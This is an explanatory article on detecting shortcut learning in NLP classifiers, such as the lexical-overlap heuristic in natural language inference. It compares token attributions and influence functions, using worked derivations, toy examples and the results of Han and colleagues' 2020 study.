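# Detecting shortcut learning in NLP models with token attributions and influential training examples

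## Shortcuts, word highlights and influential training examples

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model learns a decision rule that works on its training data but is not part of the task, and that fails once the data shift. In natural language processing (NLP), the rule often relies on a surface pattern, such as a particular word, a punctuation mark, or the number of words that two sentences share. Such a model can score well on a standard test set because developers usually draw the test set from the same source as the training set, so the pattern holds in both.

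Accuracy alone does not expose shortcut learning, so researchers have turned to explanations of single predictions. Most of these are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them from an already trained model. Token attributions score how much each word or word piece of the input mattered to the prediction, and software usually displays the scores as coloured highlights. Instance attributions score the training examples instead, so that a person can look up the ones behind a prediction. The best-known instance attribution is the influence function, an old tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) adapted to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

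### One rule, a right answer and a wrong one

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could correctly label this pair "entailment" by working out who paid whom. It could also follow a much simpler rule and choose "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

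Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge". All the words in the unchanged hypothesis still occur in the premise, so the word-overlap rule still returns "entailment", which is now wrong. The correct answer to the original pair doesn't show which of the two methods the model used.

The pair comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, in which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a diagnostic test set around such cases, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They named the rule the lexical overlap heuristic and added two narrower, related rules. The last column of the table gives their counts of pairs that agree and disagree with each rule in the training set of MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI), a large crowdsourced collection used to train many NLI models.

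| Heuristic | A premise entails ... | Pair on which the rule fails | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis built from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | any complete subtree of its parse | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

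The rules nest: every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence also has full lexical overlap. The counts nest in the same way.

To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five on which the rule gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. Every hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise, and half the pairs are entailments. Several controls rule out other explanations for a model's errors. In the lexical overlap pairs, the hypothesis is never a continuous stretch of the premise. The team chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, because a model could reject "The book read the student" on plausibility alone. When a pair depends on the grammar of a particular verb, that verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant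 construction. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so the team counted "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as non-entailment.

They then trained four models on MNLI: one that ignores word order, one that processes words in sequence, one that works from parse trees, and BERT, a transformer pre-trained on a very large body of text. BERT reached 84.1% accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test set. On HANS, all four models almost always predicted "entailment", so their accuracy was near-perfect on the half where the heuristics are right and mostly below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. On that second half, BERT scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on pairs where the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

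People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy and did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), whereas the models' errors were almost all on non-entailments. Three linguists averaged 97%.

To test whether the fault lay in the architecture or the data, McCoy and colleagues retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built like HANS, about 8% of the size of the original training set. The models then did very well on HANS, except that the one without word order still failed where order decides the answer. So most of these networks could represent the distinction, but MNLI had provided little training signal for it. However, when the team withheld passive sentences that are entailments from the added data, BERT scored 0% on them, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the remaining passives, which were all non-entailments.

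### Correlation, reliance and a single prediction

We need separate evidence to show that overlap goes with entailment in MNLI, that the model uses overlap, and that the model used overlap to label this pair. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next.

The claim about the data concerns an artefact, which Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) define in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* using a function f(x) that equals 1 if an input has some feature and 0 otherwise. The feature is an artefact if f(x) correlates with the label in the training distribution D but not in D*, the ideal distribution of the task people want the model to learn. The correlation in D can be checked by counting. Of the 2,419 MNLI pairs with full overlap, 2,158 (89%) are entailments. Nobody can sample from D*, so deciding whether the feature correlates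 with the label there requires a judgement about what the task is. That judgement is easy for overlap, because anyone can write as many counterexamples in English as they like.

Even a clear artefact may not affect what a model learns. Pairs with full overlap make up only about 0.6% of the 392,702 in the MNLI training set, and we cannot tell from the count whether a model learns anything from them. The 261 counterexamples are also weak evidence against a model learning the overlap rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could fit those 133 by adding a rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

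Whether a model relies on overlap in general is a question about its behaviour, and answering it requires inputs for which the overlap rule and the task give different answers, such as those in HANS. The evidence is strong but indirect, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that the models' behaviour was consistent with the heuristics.

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, noted that an imbalance of answers across a group of examples implies something about a model's general behaviour, but how much the model exploits word overlap on any one example remains unclear. A model might rely on overlap for the simple template sentences in HANS but on other cues for an ordinary sentence pair. Token attributions and influence functions are meant to show what the model relies on in a particular example. Averaged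 over many inputs, they can also support claims about its general behaviour.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also distinguish between granular and abstract artefacts, a difference that affects how much either method can show. A granular artefact is found in single tokens, such as a rating of "8/10" in a film review, or the word "not", which often goes with the contradiction label in NLI data. An abstract artefact is a pattern across tokens. Lexical overlap is abstract because no word in "The actor paid the judge" is an overlap by itself.

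### Scoring the words of the input

A text classifier turns each token into a vector, its embedding xᵢ, and uses all n embeddings to compute an output f for a given class. The gradient of f with respect to xᵢ, written gᵢ, is the vector of rates at which the output changes as each coordinate of that embedding changes. Four methods recur in research on shortcuts, and the formulas below follow *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021).

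The gradient norm is the length of that vector:

score(i) = ‖gᵢ‖

The score measures how strongly a small change to the token affects the output. Because the score is a length, it is never negative, so it does not distinguish a token that supports the predicted class from one that counts against it.

Gradient times input takes the dot product with the embedding itself:

score(i) = gᵢ · xᵢ

This is a linear estimate of what the token adds compared with an all-zero embedding, and it can be positive or negative. Han and colleagues use a version based on the loss for the predicted label, −∇L · xᵢ, where a positive score means the token supports the prediction.

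Integrated gradients averages the gradient over m points on the way from a baseline b, which stands for an input without information, to the real input x:

score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input because the gradient at the input alone can miss important words. The output of a well-fitted network can saturate, leaving that gradient close to zero even for a word that decided the prediction. The user has to choose the baseline, for instance all zeros or the embedding of a placeholder for a missing word.

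LIME needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the input with random tokens masked or deleted, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs. With mⱼᵢ equal to 1 if copy j keeps token i and 0 if not, it chooses weights w to minimise

Σⱼ πⱼ (f(copy j) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢ mⱼᵢ)²

where πⱼ is larger for copies closer to the original. The score of token i is wᵢ. The idea is that even a complicated model may look roughly linear in the neighbourhood of one input.

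These definitions of "mattered" differ and can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a BERT sentiment classifier processes a sentence that contains the token "eastwood". The gradient norm ranks that token highest, gradient times input and LIME rank it lowest, and integrated gradients ranks it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with a label could not tell from these rankings whether the sentence is evidence for or against that suspicion.

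Even if the methods agreed, they would give only one number per token, which doesn't show why the token mattered or whether it mattered alone or together with others. For example, let a be 1 if the word "actor" occurs in the premise and b be 1 if it occurs in the hypothesis, with each 0 otherwise. One model outputs a × b, so it detects overlap. Another outputs (a + b)/2, so it adds up the two occurrences without comparing them. When both occurrences are present, both models output 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each occurrence a score of ½ in both models, as does LIME if it weights the four possible copies of the input equally. The two plain gradient methods give each occurrence a score of 1 in the first model and ½ in the second, but this difference disappears once the software rescales the colours, so none of these methods' highlights show which model relies on overlap.

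Such heat maps assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption. Word overlap violates the assumption of independence. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes methods that drop this assumption and score pairs of tokens, producing an n × n table instead of a list. Isolated pairs can be hard to interpret, so later methods score pairs of longer phrases. Single-token highlights remain the most common form, and researchers have adapted them to generative language models.

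### Scoring the training examples

An influence function instead estimates what the model would have predicted if a certain training example had been absent. Measuring this directly means deleting the example and retraining the model, once for every example of interest. That is far too slow for most models, so Koh and Liang replace retraining with a derivative.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on example z. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises

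R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The example already has weight 1/n in R, so deleting it amounts to setting ε = −1/n.

At the new minimum the gradient must be zero. Write Δ for the shift from θ̂ to the new parameters, and approximate the gradients near θ̂ by straight lines:

[∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂)] + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0

Here H is the Hessian of R, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how strongly the training loss curves in each direction. Two terms now drop out. ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was the minimum of R. And since Δ is itself proportional to ε, the product of ε ∇²L and Δ is of order ε², negligible for a tiny ε. What remains is

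Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The extra weight pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They barely move where the training loss curves steeply, because moving further would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, but they move a long way where it is flat.

The chain rule carries the shift over to a test example:

dL(z_test, θ̂)/dε = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

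Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated change in test loss if z were deleted. For a neural network, H⁻¹ is too large to write out, so Koh and Liang approximate its product with the test gradient once for each test example, then take the dot product of the result with the gradient of every training example.

Sign conventions for influence scores differ. In the formula above, a negative value means that more weight on z lowers the test loss, so z helps. Han and colleagues reverse the sign and measure the loss against the label the model predicted, whether or not it was correct. In their work, removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. When the prediction is wrong, the examples with high positive scores are those that supported the mistake.

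### A three-point example

Fitting the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4) with loss ½(y − θx)² gives the least-squares estimate θ̂ = Σxy/Σx² = 10/6 = 1.667. The Hessian is Σx²/n = 6/3 = 2.

The loss gradient at the point (2, 4) gives an estimate of how much that point affects the slope. The line predicts 3.333 there, which leaves a residual of 0.667 and a gradient of −2 × 0.667 = −1.333. The slope therefore shifts by −(1/2)(−1.333) = 0.667 per unit of extra weight on the point. Deleting the point means ε = −1/3, so the estimated shift is −0.222 and the estimated slope is 1.444. Refitting the line to the two remaining points gives a slope of exactly 1.0, a shift of −0.667, so the estimated shift has the right direction but is a third of the right size.

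The shortfall comes from the term that the derivation dropped. For the point (2, 4), ∇²L is x² = 4, so ε∇²L is −1.333, which is large compared with a Hessian of 2. Including it reduces the curvature to 0.667, so the shift becomes −0.444/0.667 = −0.667 and the slope comes out at the correct value of 1.0. The point (2, 4) supplies four of the six units of curvature in the data, and the influence formula keeps that curvature after the point is removed. Each (1, 1) point supplies only one unit, so the estimated slope after removing one is much closer, at 1.778 compared with 1.8 on refitting. Influence estimates therefore err most on examples that dominate the fit, which are often the ones people want to know about.

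An influence score always applies to a specific pair of training and test examples, so the same training point can help one prediction and hurt another. At the test point (1, 2), the formula predicts that deleting the training point (2, 4) raises the loss by 0.074, while the actual increase is 0.444. At the test point (1, 1), it predicts that the same deletion lowers the loss by 0.148, while the actual decrease is 0.222.

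### Convexity, convergence and damping

The derivation used two facts that hold for the line and not for a typical neural network.

The influence formula inverts the Hessian, H, which is safe if the training loss is strictly convex, that is, if it curves upward in every direction. Such a loss has a single minimum, so retraining leads to one definite set of parameters. A neural network's loss can have many minima, and retraining from a new random start may reach a different one for reasons unrelated to the deleted example, whereas the influence formula describes a small move from the current parameters. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call this difference the warm-start gap. In modern networks the Hessian is also singular or indefinite, according to *Steering by Influence* (2026). If it is singular, some directions have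 no curvature and the inverse does not exist. If it is indefinite, some directions have negative curvature and the formula points the wrong way along them. Very small positive curvature makes the result unstable because the formula divides by a number near zero, a problem that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists.

The derivation also set ∇R(θ̂) to zero, which requires that training has reached the minimum. Developers often stop earlier, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The leftover gradient then adds a term −H⁻¹∇R to the shift, which estimates how the parameters would have changed with more training anyway. That term is the same whichever example is deleted, so Han and colleagues treat it as a constant offset, which doesn't affect the ranking of examples. Bae and colleagues argue that the influence estimate may be more useful here than real retraining, which mixes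 the effect of the deletion with the effect of longer training.

The usual fix for a bad Hessian is damping, which adds a constant λ to its diagonal and inverts H + λI instead. Every curvature rises by λ, so a large enough λ makes them all positive. Damping also shrinks the estimates. In the three-point example, λ = 2 would halve the shift from −0.222 to −0.111. Bae and colleagues show that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the training objective, which discourages moving away from the current parameters θ̂. A damped score therefore estimates how the model would respond to a deletion if it had to stay close to those parameters. For BERT, Han and colleagues set λ to 0.003 because the numerical approximation then finished in a reasonable time, but this choice also determines how strongly the penalty holds the model near its current parameters.

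Later work no longer treats a retrained model as the target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) instead targets a model that stays close to the trained one in both its outputs and its parameters, and it uses a damped matrix that never has negative curvature. Only experiments can show how well the resulting influence scores predict actual retraining in large networks.

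However accurate the influence scores are, the output is a ranked list of training examples with signs. It doesn't show what the examples have in common or which of their features made them influential. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe that readers have to work this out themselves. Someone who finds ten sentence pairs with high overlap at the top may suspect a shortcut, but the same pairs may also be short, come from one genre or share a phrasing. High overlap may also be common throughout the training set, in which case finding it at the top means little. Han and colleagues note that the presence of an artefact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. In 2020 they compared word highlights and influential examples directly, and the two disagreed on NLI.

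### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers keep confusing the two, and that the confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

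Faithfulness and plausibility can conflict when a model uses a shortcut. If the model really does rely on a stray punctuation mark, a faithful highlight marks the punctuation and looks absurd. A highlight on "paid" and "actor" looks sensible, but it may reassure a reader about a model that only matches words.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's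 decision.

The problem also applies to gradients, even though they are derivatives of the model itself. Han and colleagues call gradient-based maps locally faithful by construction, which is true for tiny changes to the embeddings. But this doesn't show that a map identifies the rule the model applies to whole words and sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating a method's supposed built-in strengths as unproven until someone has tested them.

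The common tests of word highlights erase words. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the experimenter removes the highlighted tokens, and sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds up when only those tokens remain. Sun lists the known weaknesses: erasure can produce text unlike anything in the training data, remove context that the model needed, or probe only one kind of dependence. The last weakness can be serious when a model relies on word overlap. Deleting "actor" from the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" leaves only words that occur in the premise, so a model that relied only on overlap would still predict "entailment". The test would wrongly suggest that "actor" did not matter, even though it was part of the overlap that the model relied on.

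In 2026, Sun still counts faithfulness among the open validation problems because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Jacovi and Goldberg had proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful or not. Their reason is that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. They allow that the same method might be adequate for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and fail on question answering.

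## Sentiment and inference: where the two kinds of explanation disagree

Han and colleagues computed token attributions and influence functions for the same predictions and checked whether the results were consistent. As far as they knew, nobody in NLP had compared the two kinds of explanation before. They chose sentiment analysis and NLI as contrasting tasks. In sentiment analysis, a model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and one or two strong words often determine the label. In NLI, the label depends on how the words of two sentences relate to each other. They had suspected that word highlights would be less suitable for NLI, and they read their results as confirming this.

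### Models, test inputs and cost

Both models were versions of BERT-Base, which has 12 layers. Han and colleagues froze the embeddings and the first eight layers, then trained the last four and the final classification layer. Each model was trained on 10,000 examples. The sentiment examples came from SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the NLI examples were a random sample from MNLI. The team merged MNLI's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "non-entailment" so both tasks had two labels. The sentiment model reached 89.6% accuracy on 872 held-out sentences, and the NLI model reached 84.6% on 9,815 held-out pairs.

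The frozen layers and small training sets reduced the computation needed for the influence functions, but scoring all 10,000 training examples for one typical test input still took about 10 minutes on a single graphics card. The team explained predictions for 50 random SST-2 sentences and for 30 pairs from HANS that covered all of its templates. One of their two tests also needed new influence scores for three altered versions of each input. At 10 minutes each, the 80 originals and 240 altered versions would take more than 50 hours.

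They computed the highlights with their signed version of gradient times input, in which a positive score means the token supports the prediction. They then divided each score by the sum of the absolute scores in the input. From each test input, they picked the tokens with the most positive, most negative, and median scores.

### Do influential examples contain the highlighted word?

Token scores rate individual words in the test input, while influence scores rate whole training examples, so the two cannot be correlated directly. Han and colleagues linked them through shared words. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive because of the word "charming". It probably learned this from positive training reviews that contain "charming", so those reviews should have high influence on the prediction.

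For each of the three tokens, the team averaged the influence scores of the training examples that contain it. They kept only examples with the same label as the prediction, because a word in an example with the other label affects the prediction less directly. They repeated the calculation for the top 10%, 20% and 50% of training examples and for all of them, since influence estimates tend to become less accurate further down the ranking.

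In sentiment analysis, training examples containing the most positive token generally had higher influence than those containing the other two tokens. In NLI, the trend was the opposite.

The NLI result is hard to interpret because the test assumes that a model learns from examples with the same words, and a model that has learned the overlap rule need not do so. For one HANS pair about a manager and a secretary, the most supportive training examples included a pair in which both sentences were "Because you're having fun." That pair shares no content words with the HANS pair, but its premise and hypothesis overlap completely. If a model relies on overlap, the highlighted words and the influential examples could both be correct, and this test would still find no match between them.

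Rare verbs may also have added noise. Some HANS verbs may occur only about 50 times in MNLI in a given construction, and a random sample of 10,000 MNLI pairs would contain only about one of them. An average over training examples with such a verb could therefore rest on very few cases.

### Deleting a highlighted word

For the other test, Han and colleagues deleted one of the three tokens from the test input and recomputed all the influence scores without retraining the model. They then measured how much of the original list of top influential examples was still in the new list. With 10,000 training examples, the top 0.1% is a list of ten and the top 1% is a list of 100.

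| Deleted token | Sentiment, top 0.1% | Sentiment, top 1% | NLI, top 0.1% | NLI, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Median | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most negative | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Han and colleagues expected deleting the most positive token to change the list of influential training examples most. Without that token, the model should be less confident and might even change its answer, so different examples should rank highest. Deleting the most negative token should only make the model more confident in its original answer. The sentiment results followed this pattern. In NLI, the effects of the two deletions were swapped. Deleting the most negative token changed the list most, and only a third of the top ten examples remained. The order was the same at the two intermediate cut-offs, 0.2% and 0.5%.

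In NLI, however, the two methods partly agreed. Deleting the median token left about four fifths of the list in place, far more than deleting either of the extreme tokens. So words with large scores, whether positive or negative, did affect the influence ranking. The methods disagreed about the sign, that is, which words supported the prediction and which counted against it.

The expectation itself also deserves a closer look. With two labels, let m be the model's margin, the amount by which the score of the predicted label exceeds the score of the other label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the model's confidence is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the loss for the predicted label is −log p. The gradient of that loss with respect to the model's parameters is −(1 − p)∇m. Putting this into the influence formula, with Han and colleagues' sign convention, gives the score of a training example z:

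score(z) = −(1 − p) ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The factor 1 − p is the same for every training example, so a change in confidence scales all the scores equally without changing their order. The order can change if the predicted label flips, which reverses the sign of m and therefore the ranking, or if the model processes the shortened input differently, so that ∇m points in a new direction.

If deleting the most negative token flipped the prediction, the token had supported that prediction and its score in the highlights had the wrong sign. If the deletion only changed the direction of ∇m, the score could still have been right. We can't tell from the overlap percentages which of these happened.

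Deleting a word also affects the two kinds of input differently. A film review usually keeps its verdict after losing one word. In NLI, the effect depends on which sentence the word comes from. Take the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". Deleting "secretary" from the premise leaves "secretary" in the hypothesis without a match. Deleting it from the hypothesis makes that sentence ungrammatical, but every remaining word has a match in the premise. A model that relies on overlap would probably react much more strongly to the first deletion, but the published averages pool deletions from both sentences.

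### Different rules with the same highlights

Han and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences between the tasks. They argue that single-token highlights are useful for "shallow" tasks such as sentiment analysis, but less useful when a decision depends on an interaction between several words. They suggest that influence functions may suit NLI better, although they acknowledge that influence functions don't identify the interaction either.

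The two toy models from the discussion of token scores illustrate the problem. Their inputs, x and y, each equal 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is absent. The first model, f = x·y, needs both words, and the second, g = 0.5x + 0.5y, treats them as independent cues, but their integrated gradients are identical.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores at (1, 1) are the average derivatives along the straight line of points (α, α), as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative of f with respect to x is y, which equals α on this line, so it averages 0.5. The derivative of g with respect to x is 0.5 everywhere, so it has the same average. The derivatives of both functions with respect to y also average 0.5.

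A third model, x + y − x·y, responds fully to either word, and it also gets scores of 0.5 and 0.5.

| Rule | Output with both words | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Output after deleting one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words needed: x·y | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Independent cues: 0.5x + 0.5y | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either word is enough: x + y − x·y | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 |

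Gradient times input, the method used in the 2020 comparison, gives the first two models the same scores only after Han and colleagues' rescaling. For the third model, it gives both words a score of zero because strengthening one word no longer raises the output when the other is fully present.

Any method that shares two attractive properties of integrated gradients would also give the two words identical scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and proved that it has both properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, and inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values get equal scores. In all three toy models, the difference is 1 and the two words are interchangeable, so each word must get 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in their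 conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between input features.

Integrated gradients can also divide the joint effect of two words unequally. For a product of powers, it does so in proportion to the exponents, according to a theorem in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021). The exponents in x·y are equal, so the split is even. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) gives a less even example, x + x·y². At (1, 1), integrated gradients gives x a score of 4/3 and y a score of 2/3, while gradient times input gives each of them 2. The two methods therefore disagree about whether x contributes more than y, even for the same function at the same point.

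Changing the baseline can distinguish the models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compute the scores for x·y with a baseline of (1, 0), so that the first word is already present. The second word then gets the full score of 1. It would score only 0.5 in the model with independent cues, and 0 in the model for which either word is enough. Each score equals the drop in that model's output when the second word is deleted. But a developer has to suspect a particular pair of words before choosing such a baseline, and a sentence pair contains many word pairs.

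Another solution is to score pairs of words directly. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) applies integrated gradients twice, the second time to the scores from the first, to measure how much one word's score depends on another word. For the three toy models, the pair x and y scores +0.25, 0 and −0.25. A positive score means the words reinforce each other, zero means they act independently, and a negative score means they duplicate each other.

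### Interactions in sentiment, single words in inference

The toy case shows that highlights can hide an interaction, and Janizek and colleagues found interactions in their own sentiment models too. They gave two classifiers the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the words "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The two tasks therefore probably differ in degree. Sentiment models also use combinations of words, but many reviews contain words that are enough by themselves.

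Single-token scores still have some value for NLI, however. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases. They applied three scoring techniques to BERT and another language model, BART, on an NLI dataset and a fact-checking dataset, for a total of 12 comparisons. To make the comparisons fair, they removed or kept the same number of tokens for each type of explanation.

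Deleting the tokens that an explanation ranked highest changed the model's predictions most often for single-token explanations in 7 of the 12 comparisons and for token pairs in the other 5. When only the highest-ranked tokens were kept, phrase pairs preserved the prediction best in 7 comparisons and single tokens in 3. Phrase pairs were also the most useful for training a second model to imitate the first one's predictions in 9 of 12 comparisons.

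These results weaken the claim that highlights are unsuitable for NLI, at least if the aim is to find the words a prediction depends on, but they don't refute the argument about interactions. Sun and colleagues had to split the pairs into separate tokens before deleting them, so a pair explanation got no credit for showing which words belong together. A developer needs that information to recognise an overlap rule. In HANS, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues note, even a successful attribution might highlight every token, and the reader would see no pattern.

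### Which method is right?

Conflicting explanations are common even among token attributions. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often encountered some form of disagreement between methods explaining the same prediction. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that this happens mainly because the methods measure effects differently, and less because some explanations are better than others. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the baseline and the definition of a missing feature.

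Token attributions estimate the effect of changing the input while the model stays fixed, and influence functions estimate the effect of changing the training data while the input stays fixed. Both estimates can be correct and still give different impressions of a prediction, so their disagreement on NLI doesn't show that either method failed.

The disagreement could still result from an error in either method. Gradient times input can get the sign of a word's effect wrong even when words don't interact. Suppose a model's output is 3x − 2x², where x is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is 1 with the word and 0 without it, so the word supports the output. But the gradient at x = 1 is 3 − 4 = −1, so the score is also −1, and the word wrongly counts as evidence against the output. Errors like this could reverse the order of the most positive and most negative tokens. They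 are a realistic possibility here, since Bastings and colleagues later found that gradient times input works badly on BERT. The influence scores may also be wrong because they rely on the approximations described earlier, although Han and colleagues ran a retraining check that they considered reassuring.

The 50 sentiment sentences came from the same source as the sentiment model's training data, while the 30 NLI pairs came from HANS, whose template sentences look quite different from MNLI's. The two experiments therefore differ in both the task and how familiar the test inputs were to the model, and either difference could have affected the results. Repeating both tests on ordinary MNLI pairs would help separate the two effects. It is also unclear how precise the NLI overlap percentages are, because they come from only 30 pairs and have no margins of error.

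The two methods' agreement on sentiment is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that either identifies what the model used. Both start from a gradient of the same loss, taken with respect to the word embeddings in one case and the model's parameters in the other, so they may share some errors. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that when an attribution looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. To decide between two explanations, researchers need a model whose rule they already know.

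## Measuring reliance on word overlap through influential examples

One of the 30 HANS pairs in the 2020 comparison has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted "entailment". Han and colleagues listed four training examples that strongly supported this prediction and two that strongly opposed it. The table's last column counts the words in the hypothesis that appear in exactly the same form in the premise.

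| Role | Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Because you're having fun. | Because you're having fun. | entailment | 4 of 4 |
| Supporting | ... said Lillian Carter, the president's mother, after a visit. | The president's mother visited. | entailment | 3 of 4 |
| Supporting | Inverse price caps. | Inward caps on price. | entailment | 2 of 4 |
| Supporting | Do it now, think 'bout it later. | Don't think about it now, just do it. | entailment | 5 of 8 |
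| Opposing | H'm, yes, that might be, said John. | Yes, that might be the case, said John. | non-entailment | 6 of 8 |
| Opposing | This coalition ... undertakes initiatives aimed at raising public awareness about personal finance and retirement planning. | Personal finance and retirement planning are initiatives aimed at raising public awareness. | non-entailment | 11 of 12 |

None of these examples is about managers or secretaries, but every hypothesis reuses words from its premise. Han and colleagues also noticed that the last supporting example and the last opposing one repeat phrases in reverse order, as the test pair does. They concluded that the model might be relying on word overlap instead of having learned how the active and passive voice are related.

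They noticed the reversed order by eye, on one test input, and did not count how many influential examples reverse their phrases or how often ordinary MNLI pairs do. The two reversed examples also have different labels. "Just do it" more or less follows from its premise, whereas moving "personal finance and retirement planning" to the front changes what the initiatives are. A model could correctly learn from these two examples that reversed phrases can go with either label.

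### Fitting a curve to the influence scores

Overlap is easier to count, and Han and colleagues built a measure around it. For a given test input, each training example has an influence score s, which they normalise so that the 10,000 scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each example also has an overlap rate, the share of its hypothesis's words that occur in its premise. They then fit a quadratic curve to the two:

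overlap ≈ a·s² + b·s + c

If the coefficient a is positive, the curve is U-shaped, so overlap is higher among the strongest supporters and opponents than among the examples in between. Han and colleagues expected this shape when a model uses overlap, because the most influential examples in either direction should then have high overlap. For an irrelevant feature, they expected a coefficient of zero.

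The study describes the fit only in words, so we can only infer that the curve predicts overlap from influence. This reading fits the purpose of the measure. If the curve instead predicted influence from overlap, strong supporters and strong opponents with the same high overlap would cancel out, and the coefficient a could be close to zero where the team expected it to be large. The team also applies the measure to negation. If they code negation as 1 for present and 0 for absent, it equals its own square, so a quadratic in negation could not separate the coefficient of the squared term from that of the linear term.

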